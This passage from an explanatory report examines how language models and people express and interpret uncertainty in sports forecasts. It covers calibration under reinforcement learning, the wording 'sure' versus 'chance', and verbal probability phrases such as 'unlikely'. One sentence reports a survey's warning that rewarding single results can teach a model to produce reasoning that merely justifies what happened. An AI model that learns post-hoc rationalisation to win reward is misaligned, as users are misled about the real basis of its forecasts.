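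*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found this drift with a reward based on log loss. In a simulation with known probabilities, standard GRPO pushed every forecast above 50% to the maximum of 99% and every forecast below 50% to the minimum of 1%. The calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. Accuracy was 75% either way, so counting only correct picks would have missed the problem. Training a language model to predict the outcomes of biological experiments gave similar results.

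Turtel and colleagues also saw forecasts drift toward the extremes with a Brier reward. With standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Ye and colleagues prove that with three or more possible outcomes, as in football, the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them from one outcome to another. In their experiments, it made the forecasts too extreme.

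Even without the division, a model can be slow to learn to state low confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models rarely did so to begin with. Fewer than 5% of their answers came with a confidence below 50%, even though many of those answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidences that a model states, and Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards or away from a particular value is proportional to how often the model already states it. A model that almost never says 40% therefore learns very slowly to say it.

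RLCR training lowered the calibration error of one of these models, but did not make its confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model still showed the hard–easy effect, which the training was meant to correct. Its accuracy fell by 39.1% from an easier mathematics test to a harder one, while its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

Their remedy is to teach the model a wider range of confidence values first. They had it answer each question 50 times, then set each answer's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer was right, or 0% if it was wrong. If the model got 30 of the 50 right, the targets were 80% for a correct answer and 30% for a wrong one. They then chose training examples evenly across the range. This improved calibration with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried. Cacioli found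 something similar with Gemma. Training mostly on high-confidence examples failed, while adding low-confidence ones raised the AUC to 0.774. But Gemma then almost always stated either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 points.

The choice of reward also matters when a model must produce its own answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) finds that adding a reward for correct answers to a Brier reward raises accuracy without worsening the Brier score. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single result can teach a model to produce reasoning that merely justifies what happened. For example, a model trained on one famous upset might learn to argue that the favourite was bound to lose.

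### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents on how their models should behave, including how they should handle uncertainty. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks a model to express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. In the first version, from 2024, OpenAI ranked the outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning.

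The Brier score ranks OpenAI's five outcomes in the same order. If "confident" means 95%, "hedged" means 60% and no answer counts as 50%, the scores are 0.0025 for confident and right, 0.16 for hedged and right, 0.25 for no answer, 0.36 for hedged and wrong, and 0.9025 for confident and wrong. But scoring by the plain distance between forecast and result gives the same order, and that method rewards exaggeration. The order alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge, because that depends on how much worse a confident mistake is than a hedged one.

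The ranking also suits facts better than forecasts, since giving a team a 60% chance of winning can be a good answer even if the team loses. Anthropic's request for calibration applies to forecasts more directly than the ranking does.

Users can't tell from either request how well the models meet it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found results on dozens of tests but no figure for calibration. OpenAI had published one for GPT-4 in 2023, which showed that training the model to be a chat assistant had made its calibration worse.

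## Do people hear "a 60% chance" and "60% sure" differently?

English speakers tend to use "there is a 60% chance that the home side wins" and "I'm 60% sure that the home side wins" for different kinds of uncertainty, and listeners notice the difference. This suggests that a language model should say "chance" when the doubt comes from luck and "sure" when it comes from gaps in the model's own knowledge. The evidence for using "chance" this way is stronger than the evidence for using "sure" this way.

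### When people say "sure" and when they say "chance"

Fox and Ülkümen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, argue that people can treat an uncertain event as a single case and ask how much they know about it, or treat it as one of many similar cases and ask how often such things happen. A football fan can do both at once. In one of their examples, someone is highly confident that Norway has a better team than Sweden but gives Norway only a 60% chance of beating Sweden.

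People also seem to feel differently about the two kinds of uncertainty. In a 1990 study that Fox and Ülkümen cite, participants preferred to guess the result of a football match before it was played rather than afterwards. They knew no more beforehand, but once a match is over, other people know the result.

In *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (2016), Ülkümen, Fox and Malle tested whether this distinction shows up in language. They distinguish confidence statements, which use "sure", "confident" or "certain", from likelihood statements, which use "chance", "likely", "likelihood" or "probability". "I'm 75% sure the Amazon is longer than the Nile" sounds natural, and so does "I think there's a 75% chance of at least one head in two coin flips". Swapping the two forms makes both sentences sound odd.

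They searched every *New York Times* article from 2008 and 2009 for these words and kept 965 statements in which a person expressed uncertainty about a real event. Of these, 604 were likelihood statements and 361 were confidence statements. Two judges who didn't know the hypothesis classified each statement by features such as its timing and the basis of the prediction.

| Feature of the statement | Share that used likelihood language |
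|---|---|
| Prediction from calculation or logic | 94% |
| Prediction from trends or facts | 79% |
| Prediction from intuition, or no stated basis | 51% |
| Future event | 71% |
| Present event | 46% |
| Past event | 45% |
| Speaker had no control over the event | 69% |
| Speaker had some influence over it | 21% |

The difference between past and future events disappeared when Ülkümen and colleagues accounted for the other features, but the speaker's control over the event and the basis of the prediction still mattered a lot. They also compared all 31 ways to divide the six main terms into two groups, and their own division fitted the data best.

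A chatbot's match forecast has nearly all the features that go with likelihood language. The chatbot has no control over the result, and it usually bases its forecast on records, odds or news. *New York Times* writers and the people they quote would normally use "chance" for such a forecast.

### The number matters too

In a second study, Ülkümen and colleagues asked 154 students which form sounded more natural for various events, such as the Lakers winning most of their basketball games in March. The students also rated each event on the Epistemic–Aleatory Rating Scale (EARS) by scoring, from 1 to 7, how well ten statements applied to it. Two of the statements were that the event "is in principle knowable in advance" and that it "has an element of randomness".

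On average, the students rated the Lakers question 5.4 for randomness and 3.6 for knowability. They rated the question of whether they would speak to their parents in the next week 3.3 for randomness and 4.4 for knowability. They chose "sure" slightly more often for events they rated as more knowable. Each extra point for knowability raised the share choosing "sure" by about three percentage points, and each extra point for randomness lowered it by about two.

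The probability itself had a larger effect. Students chose "sure" 62% of the time when they put the probability above 50%, and 32% of the time when they put it at 50% or below. In the paper's regression, raising the probability from 50% to 80% shifted the choice about as much as a three-point increase in knowability.

This makes it awkward for a model to use the two forms to mark two kinds of uncertainty. If Japan has a 20% chance of beating Brazil, "I'm 20% sure that Japan will win" sounds strange, whatever the source of the doubt. If the model said "sure" for favourites and "chance" for outsiders, users would learn nothing from the wording that they couldn't get from the numbers.

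### What listeners infer

Ülkümen and colleagues then tested listeners. They showed 128 students pairs of speakers who gave the same probability for the same event, one with "sure" and the other with "chance". The students had to match the speakers to possible reasons for their forecasts. One pair was about basketball:

- Dick is 70% sure that the Celtics will beat the Knicks tonight.
- George thinks there is a 70% chance that the Celtics will beat the Knicks tonight.

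The two possible reasons were that the Celtics had the stronger line-up and that they had the better win–loss record. The researchers expected students to match the line-up with Dick and the record with George, and 75% did. In another pair, one speaker was 80% sure that the Warriors had won last night, and the other thought there was an 80% chance that they had. When asked which speaker was trying to remember a result from the newspaper, 85% chose the one who was "sure".

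Over all ten pairs, agreement with the prediction ranged from 61% to 92%. The average student matched 7.8 pairs as predicted, compared with 5 by guessing. (These figures leave out 23 students who sometimes matched both reasons to the same speaker, but including them gives the same pattern.)

The students saw both sentences side by side, which made the difference in wording hard to miss. The experiment shows that people can tell the two forms apart when asked to, but a chatbot user normally sees only one and may not think about its wording.

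The Celtics example also shows a problem with using "sure" to admit ignorance. The students took "70% sure" to mean that Dick had compared the two line-ups, not that he was missing information. If a chatbot that hasn't seen the team sheet says "I'm 60% sure", a listener may infer that it has studied this particular match, which is the opposite of what it should convey.

Further work that Ülkümen and colleagues describe, unpublished at the time, supports this. When one expert was "60% sure" that team A would win and another thought there was a "60% chance" that team B would, listeners tended to side with the first. The preference seemed stronger when both speakers had more expertise. Saying "sure" may therefore make a forecast more persuasive without making it more accurate. It may also affect how people judge the forecaster once they know the result.

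### Does "sure" change the number?

Wording can also affect what people think about when they estimate a probability. Ülkümen and colleagues asked 299 students to estimate the probability that a friend, Tom, had worn a cap the day before. Each student got two clues: a personal impression from seeing Tom in a lecture and a fact about how often he wears a cap. Half completed the sentence "I am __% sure" and the other half "I'd say there is a __% chance".

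The personal impression influenced the "sure" group more, and the frequency influenced the "chance" group more, but the two groups' average answers didn't differ significantly. People seem to read 60% as roughly the same probability in both forms, even if they arrive at it differently.

Most of these experiments compared "I am 60% sure" with "I think there is a 60% chance". They included "I think" because "there is a 60% chance" sounds like an objective fact, while "I am 60% sure" is clearly an opinion. Without those words, the statements would have differed in objectivity as well as in whether they used confidence or likelihood language. In a follow-up that Ülkümen and colleagues report, people completed sentences that varied both features. Objective wording such as "it is fairly certain" made them think of uncertainty in the outside world, and subjective wording made them think of uncertainty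 in the speaker's mind. The choice between confidence and likelihood language separately affected whether they thought of knowable or random events.

A chatbot that says "there is a 60% chance" may therefore sound both more authoritative and more focused on luck than one that says "I'm 60% sure." "I think there's a 60% chance" keeps the reference to luck but makes clear that the figure is the model's own estimate.

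### One game or one of three

How people see a game also affects the probability they give it. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked 75 basketball fans to give probabilities for three upcoming NBA games. For each game, some fans saw only its date, while others saw that date listed with two others on which the same teams would play.

| Forecast | One date shown | Three dates shown |
|---|---|---|
| Bulls beat Pistons | 72% | 63% |
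| Raptors beat Hornets | 73% | 63% |
| Grizzlies beat Clippers | 61% | 60% |

The extra dates give no information about which team is better, but on average they moved the forecasts towards 50%. Tannenbaum and colleagues think a list of games reminds people that results vary from one meeting to the next. That is plausible, but the two groups gave similar ratings when asked how knowable or random a typical NBA game is. The researchers suggest that the question was too general, or their shortened scale too crude, to detect a difference.

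In a larger study before the 2015 US college basketball tournament, 150 fans forecast 28 first-round games and rated some of them on the EARS. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the ratings into one score from 1 (random) to 7 (knowable). Forecasts were 3.7 percentage points further from 50% for each extra point on this score. In the quarter of ratings closest to knowable, the median forecast for likely winners was 85%, and 16% of forecasts were completely certain. In the quarter closest to random, the median was 70%, and no forecasts were completely certain.

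### How strongly people react to evidence

Two fans can agree about how much better one team is and still give different probabilities. Tannenbaum and colleagues describe this difference with an exponent, k:

odds that A beats B = (strength of A / strength of B)^k

The odds are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. Suppose a fan gives the stronger team a strength of 100 and the weaker one about 67, a ratio of 1.5. If k is 1, the stronger team's odds are 1.5, so its probability of winning is 1.5/2.5 = 60%. If k is 2, the odds are 1.5² = 2.25 and the probability is 2.25/3.25, or 69%. If k is 0, the fan says 50% however large the gap in strength.

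Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log odds = k × log(strength ratio)

so k is the slope of a straight line, and researchers can estimate it from people's strength ratings and forecasts. Tannenbaum and colleagues did this for twelve topics with about 200 online participants. Soccer, American football and baseball had the lowest scores for knowability, about 2.4 to 2.5 out of 7. Questions about the sizes of oceans and US states scored above 6. The more knowable people thought a topic was, the higher their k tended to be, with a correlation of 0.88 across the twelve topics.

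Much of this is reasonable, because an ocean that is 50% larger than another is certainly larger, while a team that is 50% stronger can still lose. To test whether perception alone makes a difference, Tannenbaum and colleagues had 100 students play a game of predicting whether an X or an O would appear next. They told half the students to look for a pattern and the other half that the order was random. All the students then forecast which of two cities would be warmer on a certain day.

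The students who had looked for patterns had a k of 1.44, and the others had a k of 0.97. At a strength ratio of 1.5, those values correspond to forecasts of 64% and 60%. Because the sample was small and the test was one-tailed (p = 0.021), this is only moderate evidence that a change in outlook can make forecasts more extreme.

### Bolder but no more accurate

Seeing games as more knowable did not make the basketball fans better at picking winners. Their Brier scores didn't differ reliably either. Tannenbaum and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which bolder forecasts improve resolution but worsen calibration.

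| Fans' view of the games | Brier score | Miscalibration penalty | Resolution credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowable quarter | 0.214 | 0.008 | 0.070 |
| Most random quarter | 0.192 | 0.002 | 0.039 |

The resolution figures may not measure individual fans' skill. By Murphy's decomposition, the first row implies an uncertainty term of 0.214 − 0.008 + 0.070 = 0.276, but this term can't exceed 0.25 for an event with two outcomes. The researchers probably calculated the penalty and credit for each range of probabilities across all the fans, then averaged them over the forecasts in each quarter. If so, a fan who often says 90% gets a high resolution credit because teams that the whole group rated at 90% usually won, whether or not this fan is good at telling which teams deserve 90%.

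The safer finding is that confident forecasts did better on easy games and worse on hard ones. Someone who sees basketball as knowable will forecast more confidently, and so will do well when a top seed beats a weak team but badly when games are close or the favourites lose.

### Do people dislike uncertain advice?

A company might worry that users will stop trusting a chatbot that keeps saying "60%". *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) tested this in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In the main design, people received advice about a sporting event, made their own forecast and rated the advice. In some studies they chose between two advisors instead.

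People gave lower ratings to advisors who said they were "not sure", but not to advisors who gave a numerical probability or a range of outcomes, or who said that one result was "more likely" than another. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, a summary of the research, notes that participants did dislike it when an advisor who otherwise seemed confident added "probably". When people chose between advisors directly, most preferred the one whose advice included some uncertainty.

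Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found something similar for numerical estimates. In all but one of the studies they summarize, people chose an advisor's forecast over their own more often when the advisor's included a confidence interval, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

"I'm not sure" admits ignorance, but unlike "60%", it also gives the listener no idea how unsure the advisor is. The results therefore don't establish that people forgive uncertainty about luck but punish admissions of ignorance. A fairer test would compare "60%" with an equally specific admission of ignorance, such as "I haven't seen the line-ups, and they could move this by ten points".

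The reaction also depends on the listener. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports experiments on several topics, including sport, in which people who did badly on a test of reflective thinking took high confidence as a sign of expertise. Those who did well tended to see high confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation gave good reason for it. Advisors could also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence, if they varied it more from one prediction to the next. This fits the idea of resolution, since a forecaster who says 55% about one match and 80% about another appears to know the difference between them.

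Ranges help an expert's credibility in some studies, and precise figures help in others. Rude (2023) suggests that the kind of uncertainty people perceive may explain the difference. If so, an expert might gain credibility by giving a range for an event that seems random, but lose it by giving a range for something an expert ought to know.

### Telling people which kind of uncertainty an AI has

In these studies of advice, the wording at most hints at the type of uncertainty. In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) explicitly told people which type of uncertainty an AI system had. Participants estimated a house price, saw a price range that they were told came from an AI, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers simulated the advice to control the width of the range.

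They measured reliance by how far people moved towards the middle of the AI's range:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of advice of 0 means a person ignored the AI's estimate, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. Someone who first estimates $200,000, sees an AI estimate of $300,000 and revises their own to $250,000 has a weight of 0.5.

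In the first experiment, 40 people learned that the AI's uncertainty was "data uncertainty", which comes from natural variation in prices. Another 40 learned that it was "knowledge uncertainty", which comes from the AI having seen too few similar houses. Both groups relied on the advice less when the AI's range was wider. Among people whose first estimate fell outside that range, widening it from 3% to 90% either side of the AI's estimate lowered the weight of advice by about 0.29 in the data uncertainty group and 0.44 in the knowledge uncertainty group.

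The difference between those two declines wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08), but Holstein and colleagues conclude that people showed "a more pronounced decrease" in reliance for epistemic uncertainty. That claim is stronger than their test supports. The experiment doesn't rule out a difference either, because the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no extra effect of the "knowledge" label to an effect that would roughly double the decline.

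In the second experiment, another 80 people saw the AI's price range, and some of them also saw separate ratings for the two kinds of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the separate ratings and 0.48 without them, not a significant difference. People who saw the ratings relied on the AI less as either kind of uncertainty rose, and their reliance did not differ significantly between the two kinds at any level. An exploratory analysis suggested that people rejected the advice more often when they could see that one source of uncertainty was high.

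These participants had more help than a chatbot user would. They had read a tutorial on the two kinds of uncertainty, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test. If even they responded to both kinds in much the same way, changing "chance" to "sure" in a single sentence is unlikely to have a large effect on what users do. However, the study used house prices rather than matches, and Holstein and colleagues measured only how much people relied on the advice, not whether they should have.

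### Should a model say "sure" when it lacks information?

"Chance" is a good word for the probability of a future result. English speakers tend to prefer it for random events, and it suggests reasoning from how often such events happen. It also works for both outsiders and favourites.

"Sure" suits a question that already has an answer. If a user asks who won last night and the model can't search the web, "I'm 80% sure the Warriors won" is natural English, because all the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Even so, the listener study suggests that people may assume the model half-remembers the result, when it may only be guessing from the strength of the teams.

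A model forecasting a match has to convey both kinds of uncertainty, and one number with one verb can't do that. Ülkümen and colleagues point out that a speaker can combine the two forms, for example by being "fairly certain" that a team has a high probability of winning. The probability describes the match, and "fairly certain" describes the speaker's trust in that probability. A model could do the same more plainly by giving the chance of a win and then saying what it hasn't checked.

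The research on "sure" and "chance" is also almost entirely about human speakers. Ülkümen and colleagues left predictions by machines and algorithms out of the newspaper study, and the speakers in the listener study had names like Dick and George. The researchers suggest that "a 90% chance" from an expert witness can sound like the output of a statistical model, while "90% sure" sounds like personal judgment. Listeners may hear a chatbot differently, because people who know they are talking to a program might assume that both phrases are based on statistics.

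There is even less evidence for other languages. Ülkümen, a native Turkish speaker, distinguishes *emin* (sure) from *olasılık* (probability), and Malle makes a similar distinction in German between *überzeugt* and *wahrscheinlich*. In informal interviews, student speakers of ten other languages, including Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Igbo, all easily named separate terms for confidence and likelihood. But the existence of separate terms doesn't show that a Spanish or Chinese speaker who hears the equivalent of "60% sure" would infer the same things about the forecaster as the American students did.

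## What do people and models mean by words such as "likely"?

People rarely give percentages when they talk about a match. They say that Brazil are likely to win, that Japan have a chance or that a draw is possible. These are called verbal probability phrases, and when a chatbot uses one, the reader has to turn it back into roughly the right number.

In March 1951, US intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "a serious possibility". *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) recounts that a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65%, but the official had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked the other board members, who had agreed to the same wording, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

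Kent and a colleague drew up a chart to prevent this. They first tried to define eleven phrases, but decided that the evidence in intelligence work was too rough for such fine distinctions, and cut the list to five:

| Phrase | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

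Kent treated "likely" as a synonym for "probable", and "unlikely" and "doubtful" as synonyms for "probably not". A side with a 30% chance is therefore "unlikely" to win, while a 15% chance falls in a gap between two rows of his table. He wanted to keep "possible" for events on which nobody could quote odds. He pointed out that any horse in a race of ten, even one with three legs, could possibly win.

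Some of his colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that his definitions gave language false precision. The chart never became official. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey by Wark from the same period, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

### What numbers readers give

Kucharski, in *CAPphrase*, published the results in 2026 of an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. These are some that a match preview might use, with figures calculated by Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*:

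| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Very good chance | 80% | 70–90% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |
| Chances are slight | 10% | 5–25% |

None of the 19 phrases had a median between 20% and 40%, so none suits an underdog with a 30% chance of winning. The typical reader takes "unlikely" to mean 20% and "might happen" to mean 40%.

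The participants were volunteers, mostly native English speakers and highly educated. A general audience may well agree less about what the phrases mean, since people who are better with numbers also distinguish the phrases better. The answers were also rough. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that more than half were multiples of 10 and almost a third ended in 5.

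The quiz did not include "possible" on its own. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express doubt, gives the word a range of 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) combines 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 to calculate the average probability people assign to each of 35 phrases, including "likely", "good chance", "possible" and "unlikely". The averages are spread fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite". But for 29 of the 35 phrases, results differed between studies by more than chance would explain. An average is also a poor guide to how any one reader interprets a phrase. In one study the paper cites, individual estimates for "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%.

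### How readers end up with the wrong number

Suppose a match preview describes a side with a 30% chance of winning as "unlikely to win". At least one in ten quiz participants took "unlikely" to mean 5% or less, and at least one in ten took it to mean 30% or more. If a bookmaker offers decimal odds of 4, a reader who takes the word to mean 30% expects a £10 bet to make £2 on average, while a reader who takes it to mean 5% expects the bet to lose £8.

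Statistical training may not stop people from interpreting probability words differently. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (Willems, Albers and Smeets, 2019) surveyed 881 Dutch speakers, including statisticians, about 29 phrases and found large variation. Each person tends to use a phrase consistently, so we can learn what a friend means by "likely", but a chatbot writes for millions of people who interpret the word differently.

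Ulmer and colleagues also cite a 1986 experiment by Wallsten and colleagues in which people gave the same phrase a higher probability when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. "A draw is possible" will probably suggest a higher probability than "a 5–0 win is possible", because people know that draws are more common. For the 30% underdog, "they might win" should suggest a higher probability to someone who remembers many upsets than to someone who thinks the favourite nearly always wins.

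The severity of an outcome also affects how people interpret these words. In a 2006 experiment by Bonnefon and Villejoubert, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. Listeners seem to suspect that the speaker is softening bad news, and speakers sometimes do. In *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, Dhami and Mandel review a study in which people had to tell a friend that his shares had a 50% chance of losing value. Those trying to be tactful were more likely to call this "a small probability", while those who only wanted to inform him were more likely to say "evenly probable".

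If the same happens in football, a Brazil supporter who reads that Japan "could win" might think the forecaster is softening bad news, when the forecaster just means 30%. Listeners can also correct too little for softening. In one experiment, where a speaker chose the words and a listener interpreted them, speakers softened the more serious outcome so much that listeners could end up judging it less probable.

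Phrases also differ in direction, which the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun have studied. "There's a small chance that Japan will win" and "It's doubtful that Japan will win" could both describe a 30% chance, but the first makes the reader think of how Japan might win and the second of why they won't. Dhami and Mandel cite a study in which people were more willing to recommend a medical treatment when a positive phrase described its chance of working than when a negative phrase did, even though they took the negative phrase to mean a higher probability.

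Direction also affects how much credibility a forecaster loses when an improbable event happens. Forecasters who had said "a small chance" lost less than those who had said "doubtful", and forecasters who had said "unlikely" lost more than those who had said "20%" or "10–30%". So if the underdog wins, two people who gave it the same chance may lose different amounts of credibility because they expressed that chance differently.

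Phrases that look like opposites don't always convey probabilities that add up to 100%. Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, asked 188 people to assign probabilities to 41 expressions. "Quite likely" averaged 79%, and "quite unlikely" averaged 11% rather than 21%. If Brazil play Japan in a knockout tie, where one side must go through, a reader using these averages would give Japan a 21% chance after reading "Brazil are quite likely to go through", but 11% after reading "Japan are quite unlikely to go through".

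### Fixed vocabularies

Several organizations have given their phrases official meanings, as Kent wanted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "unlikely" as at most 33%.

David Budescu and colleagues have studied how readers interpret the IPCC's scale, with discouraging results. Dhami and Mandel report that readers' figures agreed with the IPCC's ranges only 28% of the time when the text gave the phrase alone, and 54% of the time when the range stood in brackets beside it. Even with the range printed in the sentence, nearly half the answers fell outside it.

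Putting the definitions in a separate table helps less, because people rarely look at it. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) describes an online survey by Budescu and colleagues in which participants followed the link to the table about one time in eight.

An official meaning can also differ a lot from the everyday one. In British intelligence reports, "realistic possibility" means 40–50%, but the median answer in Kucharski's quiz was 60%. When researchers based the official ranges on readers' own answers instead, agreement improved but was still far from complete.

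Even if everyone interpreted the IPCC's scale the same way, it wouldn't be very useful for football, since a 30% underdog and a 3% underdog are both "unlikely". Readers would have to rely mostly on the number, and its position seems to matter. Forecasters who wrote the phrase first, as in "unlikely, 20%", lost more credibility when the event happened than those who put the number first.

### The case for words

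Speakers still have good reason to use words. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people can rarely calculate an exact probability, and giving a number may suggest that they have. Listeners make some allowance for this, usually taking a multiple of five such as 65% as approximate, but 52% sounds exact.

People mostly prefer to express uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers. They are also more likely to use words for doubt that comes from missing knowledge and numbers for random variation, much as English speakers tend to use "sure" for the first and "chance" for the second.

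Dhami and Mandel find little support for the common argument that probabilities should be put into words because some people struggle with numbers. People who are good with numbers also do better with verbal phrases, so replacing a percentage with "unlikely" removes information without clearly helping those who struggle.

A model has the least reason to use words instead of a number when a good number already exists, as it does for any match with betting odds. Words are easier to justify for a Sunday-league match between two teams the model knows nothing about. Saying "either side could win" is then close to Kent's use of "possible", and a figure such as 43% would be false precision.

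### How models read the phrases

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models what probability each of eleven phrases stood for, ten times per phrase. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. On average, the models put the phrases in the same order as people did and closely matched people's answers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

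For most other phrases, the models gave higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for models and 37% for people. The models also showed less of the asymmetry that Lichtenstein and Newman had found. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96%, compared with 85% for people.

The upward shift was only about two percentage points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones. That difference was of borderline statistical significance, and it was not significant when the models also had to explain their answers. The results therefore give little support to the abstract's description of the shift as a bias in negative words.

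Petridis and colleagues warn that users will underestimate the probability a model assigns to an event it calls "unlikely". That follows only if models use the same scale to choose words as they do to interpret them. To check, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then separately asked what number the phrase stood for. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. For four smaller models, they differed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time.

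A model can pass this test and still mislead people. If it translates 30% as "unlikely" and "unlikely" back to 30%, it is consistent, but the typical reader in Kucharski's quiz would take "unlikely" to mean 20%.

Models can also misread what other people say. Petridis and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Belem and colleagues in which models gave a speaker's phrase a higher number when the models themselves believed the statement. People did this too, but much less. A chatbot that summarizes a pundit's "Japan might win" may therefore report a lower chance than the pundit meant because the chatbot rates Brazil as the better team.

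### Do models hedge when they should?

Chatbots have often hedged too little when not told to express uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its responses.

In a more systematic study, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues had four models write answers at five levels of confidence. They paid online workers to rate how confident 10,000 of the sentences sounded, from 0 to 100, then trained a small program to predict such ratings, with a typical error of about 7 points. With this program, they could score how confident any hedged answer sounded and compare the score with whether the answer was right.

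They asked a range of models short factual questions, first plainly and then with an instruction to hedge when uncertain. These are some of the results on SimpleQA, a hard set of questions. As before, an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Calibration error, plain question | Calibration error, told to hedge | AUC, plain question | AUC, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
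| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Tao and colleagues conclude that models are aware of their uncertainty but need prompting to express it. That fits Claude Sonnet 4 well, but prompting hardly changed GPT-5's results.

They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to hedge without being told to. The sentences it learned from expressed less confidence when its own repeated answers varied more. On one set of questions, the model's calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.28, but on SimpleQA only from 0.78 to 0.76.

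The human ratings agree with each other more than real readers would. Tao and colleagues kept only about 12,800 of the 50,000 ratings, partly by discarding those far from the average. This removed careless answers, but also much of the honest disagreement about what a phrase means. They acknowledge that one person might reasonably put "I believe the answer is apple" at 30% and another at 70%.

A model that seems to hedge badly might still be using words consistently, but with its own meanings. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tried to work out those meanings by giving GPT-4o a list of phrases to use, then finding the value for each phrase that best predicted whether the answers containing it were right. For science questions, "I think" came out at 0.71 and "very likely" at only 0.36. People ranked the phrases in the opposite order, putting "I think"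 at 0.63 and "very likely" at 0.85, so a user who relied on the usual meanings would have trusted the less reliable answers more.

The lowest value in the published comparison is exactly 0, for "likely", and the highest is exactly 1, for "absolutely certain", so Duan and colleagues may have rescaled the values. If so, the order of the phrases means more than the numbers. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and newer models may give different results.

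If a model's own meanings for words such as "likely" were stable, software could translate them for the user. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this stability on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question several more times and counting how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. The value of a phrase is the model's average confidence in the sentences that contain it. Suppose a model writes "I think" in three sentences, and out of ten new answers, one contradicts the first sentence, three contradict the second and five contradict the third. The confidences are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, so the value of "I think" is 0.7.

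Liu and Cohan then used these values to predict the model's confidence in new sentences. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on questions of the same kind and 0.26 on questions of a different kind. A table of values built from trivia questions could therefore be badly wrong for football. Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases also had some of the most similar values. When all of a model's hedges stand for about the same confidence, that confidence is easy to predict, but users learn very little from the hedges.

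Most models seemed to rank their phrases in a similar order across different sets of questions. Much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. So the choice between "probably" and "perhaps" carried much less information than whether the model hedged at all.

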